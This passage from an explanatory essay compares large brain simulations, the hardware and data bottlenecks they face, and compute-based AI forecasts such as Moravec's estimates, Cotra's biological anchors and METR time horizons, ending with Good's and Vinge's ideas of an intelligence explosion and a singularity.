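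Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report a simulation of 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses in their September preprint, *CerebroSim*. They used 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each node is a separate computer within the machine and has 608 processor cores.

The model divides the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and gives each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, as measured by an MRI scan. A second type of scan, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, determines the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire point, and the program draws the strength and delay of every synapse at random from a bell curve.

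The second scan provides at most one number for each ordered pair of blocks, or about 400 million numbers. The model has 100 trillion synapses, so each number has to represent about 250,000 of them.

Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, in a healthy version of the model and an epileptic one. They describe the epileptic version as more irregular and less stable, but they give no numerical comparison with recordings from people. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and signals from brain scans. They report that the main phase took about 2,900 seconds to compute, but not how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so we can't calculate a real-time factor to compare with Fudan's.

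### A mouse cortex in more detail

The mouse cortex simulation that researchers ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer in 2025 is much closer to what Markram wanted. It divides the neurons' branches into compartments and calculates the voltage and the flow of ions in each one. The Allen Institute in Seattle, which led the work with Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications, supplied the data on cell types and connections.

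The mouse cortex model run on Fugaku has 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. It has roughly two-thirds as many neurons as a real mouse's cortex, but running it took 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. LineShine's nodes had about five times the peak speed but ran nearly 10,000 times as many neurons, because that simulation modeled each neuron as a single point.

The team hopes to use the model for virtual experiments on epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease, where the branches and ion channels might well matter. The Allen Institute's published recording shows the simulated cortex at rest, not processing visual input, performing a task or controlling movement.

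### A projection reported as a demonstration

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, December 2025) described software that could run a network about the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, a new supercomputer at Germany's Jülich Research Centre. The largest network the team had actually run was much smaller, with 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. It ran on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, the most they were allowed to use.

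For larger networks, they had four GPUs each build only its own share of the network, without the rest. This showed how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take, but did not simulate any neurons firing. From these results they concluded that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, 87 times the neurons and 39 times the synapses of their largest actual run.

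Tangermann wrote that the team had "demonstrated" that a network of this size could run on JUPITER. The paper reports no such run and describes JUPITER as an upcoming machine. A full run may have taken place since, but no published account of one had been found by early October 2026.

Any neuron in the test network can connect to any other at random, so it would not have been a model of a human cortex anyway. The group has also simulated a more realistic network, which represents each of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex with one square millimetre. It has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, and ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs.

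Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich effort, expects size to matter because "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex is more doubtful. He told New Scientist that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

| Simulation | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Times slower than real time |
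|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, "cat-scale" cortex | 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 5,500 | Hundreds |
| IBM, TrueNorth design | 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 260 | 1,542 |
| Fudan, Digital Twin Brain | 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 65–119 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | – |
| Random network on Leonardo | 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 11,250 | – |
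| CerebroSim on LineShine | 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | – |

### Why the processors wait

Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, describe the cycle that most of these programs repeat thousands of times for each simulated second:

1. Each processor calculates the new voltages of its own neurons and notes which ones fired.
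2. It packs the identities of those neurons into messages.
3. The processors exchange their messages.
4. Each processor looks up the synapses that the incoming spikes reach, and adds their weights to the input of the receiving neurons, timed to take effect after the right delay.

Step 1 requires very little calculation when the model neurons are simple. Step 4 also requires little arithmetic, but a neuron's targets are scattered across memory, and fetching a weight takes much longer than adding it. In step 3, processors often have to wait for one another.

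An experiment by Schöfmann and colleagues shows that extra arithmetic capacity can do little to speed up a brain simulation. They ran the standard model of one square millimetre of cortex on four chips from the British company Graphcore, which give each core its own fast memory. The model ran 22.7 times faster than real time, slightly ahead of the neuroAIx machine. On eight chips, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time, because the extra chips added communication and simulating the neurons takes little calculation.

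The larger simulations on supercomputers also used little of their hardware's peak speed. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, about 1% of its nodes' combined peak of 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The mouse cortex simulation ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, about 2% of the peak for Fugaku's nodes. These percentages are very low, even though no real program reaches the peak.

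Spikes are hard to send efficiently over a supercomputer's network. In CerebroSim, the average message is 357 bytes long, but the links between nodes are efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sending these messages one at a time would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Each of the program's nearly 300,000 processes also has to send messages to about 19,000 others on average.

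Feng and colleagues got around much of this by making use of the time a spike takes to travel along an axon, as it does in real brains. The delay averages 76 time steps in their model, so most messages are not urgent. The program holds them back, bundles those going the same way, and sends them while the processors are doing other work. This made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than it was with the standard method of communication.

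Memory limits the size of a simulation. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20 GPUs, and a human brain about 20,000 GPUs and one to three petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of memory. Those GPUs probably couldn't run the human brain in real time. Schons estimates that it would take about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, or 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> per GPU. No current GPU comes close to that at the 1 or 2% of peak that the supercomputers managed. An event-driven program would need far less arithmetic, but it would still have to move the spikes, and Schons expects the GPUs to spend most of their time moving data.

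Arithmetic is plentiful and memory is scarce, so Feng and colleagues, like Izhikevich, can recreate synapses instead of storing them. When a neuron fires, the program gives a random-number generator a starting value based on that neuron's identity, so the generator produces the same targets, weights and delays every time. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original, with almost no effect on running time.

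A human-sized network is easier to fit into a computer if the program recreates synapses from random numbers instead of storing them, but this works only if the synapses never change. The program would have to store any synapse changed by learning, so a network simulated this way can't learn.

### What the models lack

Faster computers would finish these simulations sooner, but the simulated brains still wouldn't think, most obviously because nobody knows the strengths of the connections. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, even though it is the same size as a trained one. A human-sized network with random synapses has much the same problem, even if its overall firing rate looks realistic.

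Synapse strengths are hard to measure. Electron microscopes can show where each synapse is, but reveal little about its receptors or neurotransmitter, which help determine its effect. Recording the neurons' activity helps, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings often fit several possible sets of strengths. If two neurons always fire together just before a third does, the recording can't show which of them drives it. Researchers have to silence one and see what happens, and a whole brain would require an enormous number of such experiments.

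The largest models also lack learning. Feng and colleagues left it out because biologists don't know enough about how synapses change to specify the rules for a whole brain. Without it, their model can't form lasting memories.

Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A hungry animal and a full one have nearly the same wiring but react very differently to food, which a wiring diagram alone can't explain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that tracking these chemicals across a brain is even harder than recording spikes. They also say that the importance of glia is poorly understood.

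Finally, the large simulations have no body. CerebroSim's neurons receive random background input instead of signals from eyes or skin. The Jülich group's macaque model imitates the activity of a lightly anaesthetised monkey. Without senses or muscles, even a very accurate simulated brain could not perceive or act, so it would be hard to recognise as intelligent.

We don't know which of these gaps matter most. A model might not need glia, for example, if their effects on thought are small or easy to approximate. Zanichelli and colleagues say that which biological details are necessary is a central, unresolved question. They propose to answer it in small animals, where researchers can collect nearly complete data and then test which details a model can omit.

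### The worm and the fly

The best evidence that hardware is not the main obstacle comes from animals whose brains would take little computing power to simulate. Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons, enough for six roundworms. Biologists have now mapped the wiring of ten roundworms, but nobody has produced a faithful simulation of one.

Modellers lack complete recordings of the worm's neural activity. The best recordings cover about half of its 302 neurons for a few minutes in immobilised worms. The share falls below a third when the worm can crawl, because its head swings sideways by nearly twice its own width each second and its body bends into loops that no current software can track.

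Schons raises this to answer critics who treat the worm as proof that brain emulation can't work. He is right that small brains aren't always easy to record, and that the failure is partly due to this particular animal. But his explanation also confirms that more computing power would not have helped.

Simulations of the fruit fly brain have been more encouraging. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the complete wiring diagram of the fly's 140,000 neurons. Each model neuron responds to its inputs according to the strength of its connections and whether they excite or inhibit it. The researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. According to Schons, the model's firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and it reproduced the brain activity behind a single act of feeding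 and one of grooming.

To get this result, the researchers kept most of the virtual brain silent so it would not interfere with the feeding response. The model can't fly, court, learn or do anything else that requires many circuits at once. So it tests whether the wiring predicts what one pathway does in isolation, which is much easier than predicting what a whole fly does next.

The result is still important because the wiring and the type of each connection were enough to predict some of the activity, without anything like a full set of recordings. Work on the worm had suggested that a wiring diagram alone is nearly useless, but the fly result suggests that it can be somewhat useful for innate behaviours that depend on fairly direct pathways. Neither result required a large computer, since a gaming PC can run a network the size of a fly's brain.

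### What the missing data would cost

Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that the cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human to map either whole brain for around a billion dollars.

Proofreading is the most expensive step in mapping a brain. Software traces each neuron through millions of images, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find the mistakes. Proofreading a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of proofreading one mouse brain at $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released a tracing program that cuts this work by a factor of about 80, and Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about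 five years for $100 million. A simple extrapolation puts the first human map at about $100 billion.

Recording activity is further behind. Optical methods can follow a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements per second and a human brain 17.2 trillion, about 700 and 860,000 times as many. He doesn't expect whole-brain recordings of single cells to be possible in mammals in the near future. Without them, researchers would have to work out what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

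The most promising test uses the larval zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed simple tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. Having both datasets should let modellers check whether wiring predicts activity in the same animal. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human in the late 2040s, if funding is generous. He says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, one of whose researchers helped write the 2025 survey, also said human emulation was likely a few decades away. Both forecasts come from people who want the field to grow. No one has yet produced a good emulation of the worm.

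### Learning instead of scanning

Researchers could avoid needing the missing data altogether by building a generic brain-like network, giving it a way to learn, and letting experience set the connections. Real brains develop in roughly this way. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of letters, which take less than a gigabyte to store. Storing just one bit for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 12,500 gigabytes. The genome is too small to specify every synapse in an adult brain, so growth and learning must produce most of the detail.

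The argument shows that building a mind doesn't require scanning a brain, but not that any large network with learning synapses would be enough. A gigabyte can hold many instructions about cell types, wiring and learning rules, and biologists understand only some of them. The fly model's feeding response came from the fly's wiring without any training, which suggests that innate wiring matters a lot. Even the home-raised chimpanzees never learned language, although their brains are far more like ours than any simulation is.

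Large simulations have barely tested the idea. The synapses in IBM's 2009 model did change with activity, and IBM reported no cat-like behaviour. But the model had no body and none of a cat's experience to learn from. Even at only a hundred times slower than real time, simulating the first six months of a kitten's life would take 50 years. The lack of reported cat-like behaviour is therefore very weak evidence against a generic learning network.

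Speed matters much more for this approach than for studying a resting brain. At a real-time factor of 120, a year of childhood would take 120 years to simulate. Schöfmann and colleagues say that capturing long-term learning means following a network for hours or days of simulated time, and that modellers would like simulations to run at a hundred times real time. Their own simulation ran at 22.7 times real time, which would cover a year in 16 days. But it had only 77,000 neurons, about a millionth of the number in a human brain, and its synapses were fixed.

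Unlike the digital worm, a generic learning network needs little data from real brains but much better hardware, because it has to store all its synapses, update them as it learns, and run fast enough to gain years of experience. It also needs a learning rule that works at that scale, which biologists haven't identified.

Ordinary AI systems avoid many of these difficulties. Their designers don't need a brain scan, and they use arithmetic that suits the chips and learning rules that work well in practice, whether or not brains use them. These systems have learned to recognise images and write text, which is good evidence that a machine can acquire many human abilities without copying a brain. But we can't infer from this whether a large spiking network would acquire them too.

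## What AI systems on ordinary chips show about the estimates

Most AI systems run on GPUs, which are now cheap and fast enough that we can check the early forecasts of hardware parity. These systems show how much computation it has taken to get machines that can write and program.

### How Moravec's forecast turned out

In 1998 Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the human brain, before 2030. He had a price of about $1,000 in mind, because a machine that can do no more than people makes economic sense only if it costs less than a person.

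Makers rate GPUs in FLOP/s, so checking the forecast takes a conversion. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS<sup>0.89</sup> = 2.3 × (10<sup>8</sup>)<sup>0.89</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>7</sup>

That puts Moravec's estimate for the human brain at about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. In 2020, according to Carlsmith, Nvidia's V100, a GPU for data centres, did about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. At that rate, enough hardware to match Moravec's estimate cost about $3,000, and gaming cards gave more speed for the money. So the hardware arrived roughly on time, at least in GPUs, which do the same operation on many numbers at once. The main processor in a desktop computer is still about a hundred times too slow.

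Moravec later became less optimistic about how fast computers would improve, though his original forecast was more accurate for GPUs. Around 1999 he thought personal computers were a million times too weak and would need two or three decades to catch up. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he put the gap at 10,000 times but still expected it to take 20 or 30 years to close. A factor of a million is 20 doublings and a factor of 10,000 is about 13, so his assumed doubling time had risen from 12–18 months to 18–27 months.

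His dates for human-level ability were always later than his dates for hardware. According to a collection of predictions at Elon University, he said in 1995 that by around 2040 there would be no job people could do better than robots. The 2008 article also gives 2040 as the date for a robot with human intellect. Those forecasts aren't due yet.

Grace thought hardware as powerful as the brain would matter well before its price fell to $1,000. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far less than workers earn, so she expected someone to build human-level AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million. In 2015, renting enough computing power to match Moravec's estimate for the brain already cost about $3 an hour.

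No human-level AI followed. Grace had pointed out that if we passed human-level hardware uneventfully, we could rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important. Hardware could still matter a lot, and AI has in fact improved very quickly since.

### One GPU against one brain

Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, draws about 250 watts and has a peak speed of more than 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on low-precision integers, and about half that on floating-point numbers. So by Carlsmith's central estimate, a single chip has about the arithmetic speed of a human brain.

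A chip gets near its peak speed only if it uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. AI companies can do this by processing many inputs together, so that the chip fetches each weight once for all of them. Simulating a single brain allows much less reuse, because the program needs each synapse's weight only about once a second.

One GPU can match the human brain in arithmetic, but storing the brain's synapses takes hundreds of GPUs, even at one byte per synapse. Carlsmith's figure assumes adequate memory and communication, and he warns against using it to decide which actual computers could match a person.

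### Running a mind and producing one

A machine that can run a human-level program still needs the program. Machine learning produces programs by starting with an untrained network and repeatedly running it, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting its weights slightly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself during training.

A growing child is the obvious comparison. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took Carlsmith's central figure and assumed that a person reaches peak productivity at about 32, or a billion seconds:

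10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Moravec's paper implies a similar total. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own processors. For a human-level robot, the supercomputer would run 10<sup>17</sup> instructions per second, or 10<sup>24</sup> instructions in about four months.

AI companies had passed this total by 2022. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train in 2019. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest training runs of 2026 would take about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 400 times the total for a human lifetime.

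One explanation is that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is too low and a lifetime involves more computation than Cotra assumed. But AI systems also need far more experience than people do, and that comparison doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's speed. Cotra calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of reading. OpenAI's program for the game *Dota 2* trained on 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar on 10,000. So the learning methods of that time were much less efficient than a child's. Evolution probably explains some of the difference, since babies may be born with a rough sense of faces, objects and language.

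Training takes so much computation that a company able to train a human-level system could probably run a great many copies of it on the same hardware. For example, a cluster that performs 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days runs at about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, enough for almost 50,000 brains at Carlsmith's figure.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first asked how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. She drew several possible answers from biology and called them anchors. The medians below are from Epoch AI's summary of her results, and the weights are the probabilities she gave each anchor.

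| Anchor | What it is based on | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's FLOP/s, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's FLOP/s, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
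| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's FLOP/s, with feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's FLOP/s, with feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

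The median of the lifetime estimate is far above 10<sup>24</sup> because Cotra multiplied the child's total by about 1,000 to allow for inefficient learning. She also ruled out anything below AlphaStar's training compute and lowered the probability of everything up to 10<sup>27</sup>, reasoning that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have done it.

**Neural network.** Here she assumed a model that runs on about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for each second of human-speed experience, ten times her figure for the brain. Networks of the time had a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights), which implies about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. Bigger networks need more training examples. With roughly one example per parameter and half a minute of experience per example, the total is:

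10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second × 30 seconds × 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> examples ≈ 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP

The half-minute is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word requires almost no wait, but learning to run a company might require months, and each example would then take a million times as much computation. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

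**Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so this anchor needs far fewer examples. But evolution gets its feedback from whole lives, so each example lasts about five years on average:

10<sup>16</sup> × 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds × 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> examples ≈ 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP

Cotra doubted that engineers could design anything so compact without understanding how genes build a brain.

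**Evolution.** Nervous systems have existed for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Cotra assumed that 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors were alive at a time and that the average one was something like a tiny worm that performs 10,000 FLOP/s. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She said she had spent the least time on this estimate.

### From operations to a date

To get a date, Cotra projected how quickly these totals would come within reach. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that:

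- better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit
- the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years
- spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country

Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

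### Does the brain constrain AI at all?

Yudkowsky thought it was wrong to estimate AI hardware needs from the brain's computation. He argued that an engineer's design may use computation so differently from evolution's that the brain's total is no guide to it. For example, someone estimating in 2006 how much computing power it would take to beat a Go champion would have scaled up the programs of that time, but the program that won ten years later relied on deep networks.

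We can't tell from this argument alone whether AI will need more or less computation than the anchors suggest. Earlier forecasters mostly gave dates that were too early, but Yudkowsky thought Cotra's was too late. According to *Bio Anchors*, an archived essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky expected new methods to speed AI up on balance. He also said Moravec erred by ignoring training. That seems a little unfair given the factory supercomputers, though Moravec never accounted for training in his dates.

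Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard and still found the method useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he explains that he wanted limits on when AI might arrive. If even a crude imitation of evolution would work, transformative AI should arrive by the time anyone can afford to run one, and a cleverer method would bring it sooner.

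That answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because a looser limit can hold even if the analogy behind it is bad. But the evolution anchor is an unreliable upper limit because it counts only the computation in animals' brains. Repeating evolution would also require simulating the world the animals lived in. Nor can an upper limit be used to estimate how soon AI could come, which the forecast seems to have gotten wrong.

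### What later reviews found

Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Cotra had already changed her own median to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson had also extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who replaced the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data.

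Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Combined with the growth in computing, this makes "effective compute" grow by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 they expected, a difference that compounds to a factor of almost 700 over six years.

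Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one study of how little computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2020, and progress is much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements are left to find. She had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other and deliberately biased the estimate toward slower progress.

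Here is roughly where the 2026 training runs stand on her scale. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, a run of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is worth about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> with 2020 methods. That is past the lifetime anchor's median of 10<sup>28</sup>, but about 300 times short of the short-horizon one. If effective compute kept growing 10.7 times a year, it would take this long to reach the rest:

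| Anchor | At 10.7 times a year | At 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Medium horizon | 5 years | 9 years |
| Long horizon | 7 years | 14 years |
| Evolution | 11 years | 21 years |

Growth at the faster rate probably can't last a decade, because spending would run into the limits of the economy. But the table shows why the growth rate matters so much. At the faster rate, it would take less than nine years to cover the billionfold difference between the short-horizon and evolution anchors.

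When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model forecast human-level AI in 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound apart from one bad input, partly because 2030 is close to what many people in the field now expect. That agreement is weak support, because human-level AI hasn't arrived to test the forecast and people formed their expectations after watching the same growth in computing.

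Alexander also thinks the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds but are not human-level. This doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon is the delay before a model gets feedback in training, and a model trained on quick feedback may still learn to do long tasks. Also, no one has yet used the 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP that the anchor requires.

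His verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. Yudkowsky expected a new method to make the old measurements useless, and none has yet, but opinion has moved towards Yudkowsky's view that 2050 was too late.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a more basic objection in a comment that Alexander republished in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how far human designs fall short of nature's partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet she applied the answer to 2020 and counted algorithmic progress from that year. Starting the count 20 years earlier would cut the requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at her rate of progress, and by a factor of more than a billion at the faster rate. Nobody seems to have a good reply to this objection,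 and it makes the agreement on 2030 look more like luck.

Forecasters have since turned to measuring what AI systems can do. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI capable enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This milestone is much narrower than Cotra's, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

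### What AI systems could do in 2026

The best measurements of AI performance are on software tasks. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier had a time horizon of about five hours. METR's test included 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 usually had six attempts at each. It solved 14 of them at least once and four every time.

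The figure of 12 hours is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 long tasks, and for 14 of them it had to estimate how long a person would take. By May, METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), which would take a person weeks or months. They didn't do it perfectly, and the goals were unusually well specified.

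In January Cotra expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She still rated AI systems below human researchers in creativity and in judging which research is worth doing.

She thinks AI may be able to complete long projects because a project that takes several months is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, unlike debugging a single fault, which is hard to divide. If few jobs really need a year of unbroken thought, AI may not need to learn from year-long examples, in which case her old long-horizon anchor is too high. She doubts that every project divides so neatly, because people work better when they understand the whole project.

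### One scale from mouse to human

Cotra's framework implied that the AI models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what they could do. It is hard to say what would have been. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and each takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word). At a human reading speed of about three tokens a second, that is:

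175 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s

This is about what Cotra's figures imply for a mouse brain, and a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure for a human one. There is no sensible way to say whether GPT-3 or a mouse is more capable, because their abilities are so different. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, but even with a body it couldn't find food in an unfamiliar field or escape from a cat, both of which a mouse can do.

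Moravec's robots show the same problem over time. In 2008 he expected the following order:

| Level | MIPS | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 20,000 | Vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, by 2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from rewards and penalties on the job |
| Monkey | 5 million | Explain why there are candles on the dinner table |
| Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalise |

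When he wrote this, high-end desktop computers already reached 50,000 MIPS, more than his lizard needed, but nobody could buy the lizard robot in 2010. Skills from the top of the ladder arrived before skills from the bottom. By the end of 2022, chatbots could explain the candles and make a fair attempt at abstract reasoning, while a robot that reliably did all the lizard's chores was still not an ordinary household product.

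Moravec's 1998 paper has a better picture, in which human abilities form a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Growing computer power is a flood that covers the lowlands first. Unlike a ladder of animals, this picture allows a machine to be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. Its weakness is that it treats each ability's difficulty as fixed. Conversation turned out to be easier for machines than its place near the peaks suggested, largely because there was a huge amount of text to learn from. Robots have much less recorded experience of handling objects.

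He also said he would be proved wrong if robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain but still couldn't manage some animal or human skills. By his figures they have had enough for years, so their lack of household skills counts against the idea that processing speed is the main obstacle. It doesn't yet show that brains have some ability that computers can't have, because nobody has trained a robot on anything like a lifetime of physical experience.

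Animals can be ranked by their brains, even roughly, only because they have so much in common. Every mammal has to see, move, feed itself and learn from experience. An AI system's abilities depend much more on what its makers trained it to do. Its FLOP/s measure the computing power it uses when running, and its training compute roughly indicates how good it is likely to be at the tasks it trained on, but neither figure can be used to place it on a scale from mouse to human.

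## What "technological singularity" means and which meanings hardware could satisfy

Suppose someone built a machine that could do every mental task a person can. Whether that would be a singularity depends on what you mean by the word. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in use. He found several of them in the essay that established the term, written in 1993 by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

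This use of "singularity" goes back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann. They had discussed how accelerating technological change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The remark doesn't mention intelligent machines.

### Good's intelligence explosion

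The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher Chalmers quotes the main passage in *The Singularity* (2010). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

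A machine that merely equals people doesn't meet this definition. But Good had required less in a 1959 report, excerpted on the quotation page *Irving John Good*. He wrote that the "explosion" begins once a machine is "good enough" to be put to work designing a better one. A machine might meet this requirement by matching the engineers who design machines, even if it were worse than people at everything else.

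### Vinge's limit on prediction

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected that machines or enhanced humans would exceed human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called this a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it to the rise of humans. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can try out a plan in their heads. Minds that could do this far faster than we do would be as different from us as we are from other animals, and we could not foresee what they would do.

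Superhuman intelligence is essential to Vinge's meaning. Without it, he wrote, technology would bring only riches that people never properly absorbed. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed could turn one kind of mind into another, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

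Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before hardware was as powerful as a brain. He expected the software to take so many false starts that it would arrive only on much more powerful machines. He also described how hardware could prevent a singularity. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of the time might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complicated chips. Hardware has kept improving well past that date.

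### Kurzweil's period of rapid change

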